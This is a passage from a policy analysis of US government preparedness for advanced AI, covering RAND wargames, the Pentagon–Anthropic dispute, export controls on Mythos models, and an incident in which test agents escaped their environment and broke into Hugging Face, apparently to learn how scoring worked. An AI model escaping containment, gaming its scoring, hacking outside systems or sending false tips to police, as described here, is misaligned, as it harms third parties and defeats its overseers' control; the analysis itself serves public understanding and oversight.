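| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. The officials came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, among others, and included former deputy secretaries. The third run was mostly a discussion among junior analysts.

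In every run, the players' first problem was not knowing who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players wanted a way to trace the attack quickly.

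They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were, whether the government could switch them off, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also depend on the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

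After the second briefing, the players wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In two runs, they disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. Players in one run noticed that the agents had probably taken over the communications networks officials would use to coordinate a response.

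*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise closer to the debate over a national AGI project. In the scenario, US intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that its model has reached AGI and asks for government support.

The players had trouble judging whether either claim was credible. They also disagreed about what China would gain by being first, which determined what they recommended. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who mainly feared the technology itself were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country to have a lasting advantage wanted the government to move so fast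 that it would have to bypass its normal procedures. The game-theory models of an AI race do not settle this disagreement, and the players had no federal assessment of the technology that could have narrowed it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run ten times, with 119 players in total. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether AI merely helps people who could already make such weapons or changes the threat completely, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases.

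### How much the exercises prove

RAND designed the exercises to find out which capabilities players wished they had, so a list of missing capabilities was likely however prepared the government was. The published method doesn't mention a budget that would have forced players to choose among those capabilities. The exercises also can't measure performance, because a fictional crisis has no correct answer to score decisions against.

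The format may also make the government look less informed than it is. Real cabinet members can ask their departments for facts, while players have only a short briefing from a facilitator. If a player can't say which water systems are vulnerable, someone at CISA still might be able to, even after the agency's staff losses.

Smith and colleagues disclose that RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded research on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors do not influence its findings. The choice of scenarios still matters, because participants who spend two hours on a robot uprising will probably leave more worried about one.

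The finding about attribution holds up well despite all this. It came up in all four runs, and it doesn't depend on the players' expertise, because China and a runaway program call for different responses. The premise has also become less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, though that attack was far smaller in scale than the exercise's scenario.

RAND plans a better test, in which players would face the same attack but could trace it quickly. If their decisions did not improve, the government would have less reason to pay for that ability. To measure performance directly, the government could hold unannounced drills. For example, it could call the operator of a large data center at night and time how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect a cluster.

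### An insider's warning and what auditors counted

*DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) is a speech by Mark Beall, who worked in the Pentagon during Trump's first term. He spoke for himself, not the department, and argued for a program of his own. He thought that many people in Washington either didn't know that AGI might come soon or didn't believe it. He partly blamed those most worried about AI, who had avoided discussing it with officials because they feared that interest from Washington would speed up the race.

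Beall thought the country had perhaps 1,000 days, until early 2028, to prepare. He wanted plans for raids on data centers, missile strikes and the assassination of AI researchers. He also wanted classified tests of frontier models, Manhattan Project-scale research on controlling AI, and an AGI treaty with China. If AGI threatened the constitutional order, he would consider nationalization.

Beall's impression of Washington seems to conflict with Buchanan's account of a White House that took forecasts of powerful AI seriously. Both can be right, because a few presidential advisers may have understood the forecasts while most of Congress and the departments did not. Neither man could say how many officials held each view. Beall's description also soon became outdated. By the end of 2025 Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, although a law is weak evidence that the officials who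 must carry it out take AGI seriously.

Auditors can provide firmer evidence than an insider's impression because they count things that don't depend on forecasts about AI. The Government Accountability Office found vacancies at the Pentagon's AI oversight office, meaning it had fewer people than the department had decided it needed. But this finding doesn't show whether a full staff would be enough, or how the Pentagon would respond if an AI system failed during an operation.

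### The 2025 roundtable on "no-regrets" steps

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) summarizes a meeting of about 80 people at the Capitol on September 18, 2025. They came from government, national security institutions, universities, companies and civil society. Democratic Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part, as did experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive and even whether the term was useful.

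They did agree on "no-regrets" steps, preparations worth making however fast AI develops. Agencies would plan for misuse and loss of control, and rehearse those plans. Developers would have a trusted channel for reporting incidents. The federation's list of options adds government testing of models and coordination with allies. It also includes a central office, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine intelligence and planning from many agencies without directing AI development. Officials would watch for particular abilities that signal approaching danger, such as automating a large part of research, instead of waiting for someone to announce AGI.

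The participants were wary of describing competition with China as a simple race. China's "AI Plus" policy aims for 90% adoption of AI across the economy by 2030, and several speakers thought AGI played a smaller part in China's strategy than in Silicon Valley's. Like Chessen and Martell, they thought wide use of AI might matter more than having the best model. They also thought rivalry between companies drove the race more than governments did. Speakers therefore doubted that a secret, centralized Manhattan Project for AI was feasible, and thought it might do harm.

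This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped organize and paid for the meeting. The participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, and the Federation of American Scientists reports no vote, so readers can't tell who agreed with what. People who come to the Capitol to discuss AGI are also more likely than most to think the government should do more about it.

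"No-regrets" steps also have drawbacks. The government has few people who understand frontier AI, and a new coordination office would compete for them with CAISI and the NSA. Rehearsals are easier to justify because they take little time and may reveal which other steps are worth funding.

### Whether AI needs its own emergency plans

Most of these researchers recommend more specialized capacity, as specialists in the subject might be expected to. The contrary view is that the country should strengthen the systems it already has for emergencies of every kind. If the power fails, a hospital needs generators and repair crews whether the cause is a storm, a foreign army or an AI agent. On this view, a detailed AI plan written too early would prepare officials for the wrong threat.

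The studies support this. The Robot Insurgency players found several measures that would help no matter who had attacked, such as protecting military communications and isolating infected data centers. The top priority in the Viral Uplift exercise, disease surveillance, would be just as useful against a natural virus. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also calls for resilience and risk management to be core parts of national AI strategy. Specialized plans can also go out of date quickly. A plan based on federal law in July 2024 would have relied on company reports that stopped being compulsory in January 2025.

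In a background paper for the Capitol meeting, Oliver Stephenson warns that some measures may be essential if AGI is imminent but unnecessary or even counterproductive if AI develops gradually. Strict limits on access to models, for instance, could prevent misuse but would also hold back useful products and safety research.

The general disaster-response system also has weaknesses, however. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 federal review that found significant gaps in planning, training, exercises and coordination for disasters of all kinds. The system also responds mostly after damage has begun. Disaster agencies can restore electricity, but they can't retrieve stolen model weights or judge whether a company's claim to have built AGI is true, and they wouldn't know from experience with hurricanes when to stop a training run.

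The better argument is for dividing the work, with general preparations covering the consequences that AI shares with other disasters and a small specialist staff dealing with the models themselves. That staff would need plans built around decisions rather than a single scenario for how AI goes wrong. These plans can be short. Wasil and colleagues suggest flowcharts and contact lists, and cite the Transportation Department's emergency response guidebook as an example. A current list of the people who can disconnect each large data center would help against a rogue agent or a foreign intruder, and officials could compile it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

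## January to August 2026: the Pentagon dispute, Mythos and the first emergency decisions

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against an AI model for the first time, and within hours Anthropic had shut off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. Anthropic and the government were still in court over the government's attempt to ban the company's products, which some federal agencies relied on. Officials now had to settle questions that players had struggled with in RAND's exercises, such as whose account of a model to believe and who could order a shutdown.

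### The attempt to ban Anthropic

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth about $200 million in July 2025, according to *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), from the security blog The CyberSec Guru. The company barred the Pentagon from using Claude, its family of AI models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly demanded that all AI contracts allow any lawful use. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon held that a private company could not dictate how the government used its tools in a national security emergency.

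Both sides had a reasonable case. A commander can't stop mid-operation to check whether a supplier's terms allow it, and in a democracy Congress and the courts should set the limits on surveillance. But a company can refuse to sell its product for a use it considers dangerous, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants that DuPont ran, so it could have replaced a reluctant contractor and kept the machinery. The Pentagon, by contrast, had access to Claude only on terms that Anthropic accepted.

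In late February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, to label the company a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it drop the conditions. The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage the armed forces. Amodei called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential to national security. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), which quotes Amodei, adds that Hegseth did not explain why a security risk could stay in classified networks for another six months.

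On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures. Hegseth called the decision final and gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

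In a March 6 memo, the Pentagon ordered senior leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the memo allowed exemptions for "mission-critical activities" in rare cases. In its April *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers to comply with the order.

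Anthropic sued in March. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the company had made itself untrustworthy by trying to restrict the military's use of its models, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports. Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders filed briefs supporting Anthropic. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked both the designation and Trump's directive to the agencies while the case continued, Fortune (2026) reported. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, then made Claude available to agencies again.

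Even after the injunction, Anthropic still could not get Pentagon contracts in mid-April, though it could do business with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In a July 9 memo, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report their findings by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained the memo, notes that this was almost a month before the Pentagon's deadline.

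The court later reviewed the government's evidence for its measures and wrote, "The record is slim." A careful security assessment should have produced more documents. Lin had already said in March that the measures didn't seem tailored to the stated concern, and had questioned whether the government was punishing Anthropic for airing a contract dispute in public.

### Mythos and the agencies that waited for it

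While the case was going on, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. It withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to more than 40 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their systems first. An unnamed Anthropic official said the company had also briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Biden's executive order would have required Anthropic to report its safety tests, but Trump had revoked it, so the government relied on the company's willingness to share them.

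The NSA, although part of the Pentagon, was soon using the model, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), published on April 19. Later statements by a senator and another unnamed official support the claim that intelligence agencies tested Mythos. In late April, White House staff were drafting guidance that would let other agencies get around the supply-chain designation and adopt the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

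The Pentagon was therefore telling a court that Anthropic's products endangered national security while its own intelligence agency used them to find weaknesses in computer systems. This undermined the Pentagon's legal argument and made the ban less useful as a threat, because a company has little reason to give in to a customer that can't do without its product. Anthropic was vulnerable too, since it could lose civilian business if contractors were banned from using its products. In the end, the Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic lost military work.

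The dispute also made it harder for officials to talk to Anthropic, the developer that knew most about the threat. One unnamed source described a "general prohibition" on agencies that wanted further dealings with the company. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that the government's treatment of Anthropic could make other firms and universities less willing to work with the armed forces (statement reprinted in Hampton Roads Messenger, *Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign Targeting Anthropic*). Buying from several developers would reduce the government's dependence on one developer, but only if more than one of them had a good enough model.

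CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, got Mythos later than the NSA. Two weeks after the announcement it still did not have the model, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reports that officials discussed putting CISA in charge of scanning other agencies' networks with it. CISA got full access around June 10, about nine weeks after the announcement. A week later it still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). CPO Magazine cites an inside source who says a CISA team has used Mythos to scan government software and found a "large number" of flaws.

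Technology chiefs at other agencies had similar complaints. Nextgov/FCW's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five unnamed people, who spoke mostly about the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office under Sean Cairncross. They said the office had told agencies almost nothing about Mythos, and one said it had largely kept agencies from making their own decisions about AI models. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs itself in early May. Unnamed officials cited by E&E News said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what.

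Anonymous sources may be trying to blame a rival office. One of the five was more sympathetic to the cyber office and said it had sometimes lobbied for wider access. The same person said Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check each flaw it reported and decide what to do about it. Agencies also have a good reason to delay scanning until they can store the results securely, since a list of unrepaired flaws in federal systems would be very useful to a foreign spy.

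But named officials also confirmed parts of this account. In April a spokesperson for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, said the office was not planning to change the rules on access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). On May 14 Nick Polk, who leads OMB's work on federal cybersecurity, said officials were still working out the full implications of such models. At the same event Paul Lyons, a Pentagon cyber official, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us", MeriTalk reports. The secure-storage problem could explain why access came slowly, but not why the White House failed to tell agencies what to prepare.

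CISA was also short-staffed after losing employees in 2025, and Trump's budget for the next year proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs and up to $707 million. By late May the administration may have been changing course, because CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

Private companies also wanted the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more of them to Project Glasswing, on the grounds that Anthropic did not have enough computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing more participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials thus had some say over who could use Mythos before they had a formal procedure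 for deciding this.

### What Warner said about classified systems

On June 11 Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, not weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation and affordability. The committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses: a lawyer for a technology trade group, fellows of the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, and a director of the AI Now research institute. None of them spoke for the NSA, so none could confirm what Rudd had told Warner. Social media users then wrongly claimed, based on Warner's remark, that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

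An unnamed US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems, and that it had found certain flaws within hours. This didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time, the official said. The NSA declined to comment.

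Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, also warned against taking the remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out such caveats, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advised organizations to divide their networks into isolated parts and get better at detecting intruders.

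Warner was repeating on the record what someone else had told him, and the Associated Press's anonymous source may have known more. In both accounts, Mythos seriously affected secure systems within hours. The narrower account is the safer basis for policy until the NSA publishes its findings. Even that account would matter for defense, because if a model can find in an afternoon flaws that used to take a team weeks to find, the people who maintain these systems have much less time to repair them before an enemy with a similar model finds the same flaws.

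Warner's main point, that testing should be compulsory, doesn't depend on the literal reading either. According to a transcription on a technology blog, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, he said "thank God it was Anthropic" and argued that voluntary testing would fail with a less ethical chief executive.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Nine days before the hearing, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The next day Bessent defended the voluntary approach to Warner as "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The NSA, the Treasury and CISA had 60 days to set up classified tests.

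On June 9, before those tests existed, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of a newer model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the release it tested those safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, UK AISI and outside organizations. The testers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that removes most of a model's restrictions at once.

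According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department ordered it at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

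There are at least three accounts of why the government acted:

- A jailbreak. Anthropic says the order did not specify the concern, and that officials described it only verbally as a potential narrow jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find too. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had taken safety concerns about the company to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).
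- The model's abilities. Some commentators link the order to what Rudd told Warner. On this account a repair to the safeguards would not have been enough, because the worry was how good the model was at hacking.
- Foreign access. Korean media, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials were alarmed when SK Telecom, a South Korean company, got access to Mythos 5, because they suspected it of having ties to China.

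The first account has the most support, because five Democratic senators also describe the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding in a letter to the administration (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). But the explanations could all be partly true, and each calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak within weeks and exclude a suspect partner in a day. Making the model worse at finding flaws would also make it much less useful to defenders.

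The Commerce Department signed the order, but the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They included Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access.

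The order somewhat weakened the country's own defenses. UK AISI, one of the best testers of such models, lost access because it is foreign. Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). Some early members of Project Glasswing reportedly kept the older Mythos Preview. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so removing them would hurt defenders while attackers could use something else. Many of the signatories used AI models in their own work, which gave them an interest in keeping access but also let them compare Mythos with its rivals.

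Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on June 26, and the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. The terms of the settlement are not public.

| From | To | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, April 7 | Executive Order 14409, June 2 | 56 days | Public record |
| Mythos Preview announced, April 7 | CISA has full access, about June 10 | about 64 days | Unnamed sources |
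| Fable 5 released, June 9 | Export controls, June 12 | 3 days | Senators' letter and press reports |
| Export controls, June 12 | Trusted partners regain Mythos 5, June 26 | 14 days | Senators' letter |
| Export controls, June 12 | End of the controls, June 30 | 18 days | Senators' letter |

The government handled OpenAI's next model differently. On June 26 OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, which later approved a wider release. This was less disruptive than the shutdown of Fable 5 because people had not yet begun to rely on the model. But the senators mention only discussions, not a formal order, so it is hard for outsiders to know what OpenAI agreed to or whether it had a real choice.

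Writing on August 4, the senators accepted that there might have been a real danger. They asked which laws the administration was using, whether export controls could apply to foreigners already in the United States, which officials made the decisions and how a company could appeal. They also asked what authority allowed officials to request changes to a model while the company faced the threat of export controls. They wanted answers within 30 days. Nearly two months after the shutdown, members of Congress who support restrictions on dangerous models did not know what rules the government had applied.

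They also worried that sudden shutdowns would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise may have had other causes, but the concern is reasonable because a hospital or bank won't rely on a model that might be shut down without warning.

### CAISI's budget and the bills to strengthen it

CAISI, the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, was the office best qualified to judge whether the jailbreak mattered. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But it had only about $15 million for 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI had nearly $90 million and more than three times the staff, although Britain has no frontier developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

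CAISI's position weakened during the spring. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. In May the Commerce Department deleted part of a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

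This last restriction makes it harder to compare the quality of the two institutes. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But companies write these documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. The budget and staff figures are better evidence that the British institute can do more. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a large donor to work on AI risk, so its call for a stronger CAISI is unsurprising.

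UK AISI has no direct power over companies either. Its influence comes from its position in the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the national cybersecurity agency. If the president's staff had been similarly used to consulting CAISI, its tests might have had more influence in June without any change in the law.

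Congress has been considering two ways to strengthen CAISI:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI by law and authorize $20 million for it. The House Science Committee worked on the bill in the last week of June. Some members wanted more money, but a House rule capped the amount. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, its parent agency.
- The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats opposed the draft because it would override many state AI laws, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

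The first bill would increase CAISI's budget by a third, but it would still be less than a quarter of UK AISI's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, thinks the bill would let CAISI do its current work "a little bit better". A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't by itself stop the White House from dismissing a director or ignoring a test. The second bill would give CAISI enough money to match UK AISI, but no power to delay a dangerous release.

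Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. The Energy Department would be a sensible choice, since it has supercomputers and people who can assess nuclear risks. The Pentagon would be a poor choice as long as it is in a dispute with a developer whose cooperation CAISI needs.

### Hersman's proposal for a threat center

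More money for CAISI would not give companies the government's secret information about who might misuse their models. To solve this problem, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an "AI threat fusion center", an office that would combine information that several organizations normally keep to themselves. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the events of June to a "pickup game" because the government and Anthropic had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went along.

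She argues that neither developers nor intelligence agencies can assess the danger alone, because developers know what their models can do while the agencies know what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. For example, a company might notice a user asking unusual questions about a particular toxin, and an intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons program has been stuck on that problem. But the company's staff have no clearance to hear this, and the agency never sees the user's questions.

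Hersman thinks the next crisis may involve biology, where the government is less prepared than it is for hacking. Companies and agencies have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks for years, but they have no comparable channels for biological threats, and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. She cites a 2025 study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but acknowledges that the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

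The proposal would address a weakness that the June episode exposed. Similar ideas have come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and from the 2025 Capitol roundtable. The main difficulty, as Hersman recognizes, is trust. A developer that shares an early sign of danger might receive an export control order as a result, and Anthropic had particular reason to fear this after months in court. The center would need rules on how agencies could use what companies told them. It would also need to pass its conclusions to an official with the authority to act, or the government could ignore its analysts as easily as CAISI's.

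### How the government performed

The administration can make a good case for its response. It issued an executive order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, whereas the physicists of 1939 needed about ten months to get Einstein's letter to the president. In June its controls led to the worldwide shutdown of a model three days after release, and it lifted them within three weeks, once it had an agreement. Companies cooperated throughout. Wasil and colleagues had wanted the government to be able to halt a dangerous model within 48 hours, and the Commerce Department's order took effect within a few hours.

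The government did act quickly, as this defense says, but its speed depended heavily on Anthropic. The company had warned officials about Mythos, let agencies test it, and obeyed the June order while calling it unjustified. If a developer had concealed a dangerous model, the government would not have known to act. If a developer had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. The June order also restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using them for research, which is where Wasil and colleagues expected an emergency to begin.

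The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also criticizes the quality of the decisions, blaming cuts at the agencies, contradictory views on regulation and the influence of outside interests. The think tank often opposes the administration, but the public facts support much of its criticism. Within five months the government had tried to expel Anthropic as a security risk, sought wider use of the company's best model, and then cut off foreigners' access to it.

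On the five abilities, the episode rates as follows:

| Ability | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Fair | Agencies tested the models early, but only with Anthropic's consent |
| To judge | Poor | The expert office had little influence, and the reason for the order is still in dispute |
| To decide | Fair | Officials decided within days, without an agreed procedure or a clear person in charge |
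| To act | Fair | The order worked within hours, but its legal basis is uncertain |
| To withstand | Poor | CISA waited nine weeks for a tool that the NSA already had |

The last rating is the least certain, because nobody is known to have used Mythos in a major attack on the United States during these months. CISA's wait shows that preparation was slow, but only a real attack or a realistic drill could test how well hospitals and power companies would cope.

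The poor rating for judgment would be the easiest to improve. CAISI already had the experts and had apparently tested the model. If the president had required a short written finding from them before any restriction, and another before lifting it, officials would have had to say whether they were worried about a jailbreak, a foreign partner or the model itself. Anthropic would then have known what to fix, and the senators would have had answers to several of their questions.

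## July to December 2026: AI agents that attacked outside systems, and the government's response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to July 11 to 13. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic reported on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April.

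### How officials could find out

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, so federal officials had a public warning by that day at the latest. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until July 20, when it moved to contain them, so officials couldn't have learned the cause from OpenAI before then.

Four days is fast for tracing a cyberattack, but officials were lucky that the agents belonged to an American company that investigated itself and published what it found. If the agents had belonged to a foreign developer, or to a company that wanted to hide its involvement, officials could have spent weeks unsure who had attacked, like the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

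The Anthropic breaches took longer to become public. At least three months passed between the first breach and the company's public report, although Anthropic may have told some agencies earlier. Agencies could have seen the probing of government websites in their own records, but automated programs probe public websites all the time, so an agency that noticed it would have had no obvious reason to suspect an AI developer's training run.

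Even if Trump had kept Biden's reporting duty, it would have helped only a little, because it didn't cover attacks on outsiders. Organizations outside the federal government also need warnings. Garance Burke's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

### Who had the authority to act

Several agencies had some authority to deal with the attacks, but mostly before or after they happened. CISA, for example, keeps a public catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to use. At a June hearing, subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles traced part of CISA's authority to a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). CISA can therefore warn a hospital about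 a flaw, but it has no general power to order a developer to switch off its agents.

The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could cut off foreigners' access to a model. That power was poorly suited to the July attacks, because the American company that made the agents was also running them.

Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" or uses AI agents to get at data unlawfully. This wording fits a criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank much better than it fits a company that lost control of a test, because the main federal hacking law generally requires prosecutors to show that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors might still have a case if managers knew that their agents were likely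 to escape, but a trial would come long after the damage.

OpenAI contained its agents itself, and in September it decided to pause training and other work with its most capable models. Nothing that happened that summer suggests that the government could have met Wasil and colleagues' 48-hour target if the developer had resisted.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 75 days after Hugging Face announced the attack, Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Burke writes that Trump changed his policy after the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned publicly about AI, so the change may have been due as much to public alarm as to anything officials had learned about the agents.

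The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it.

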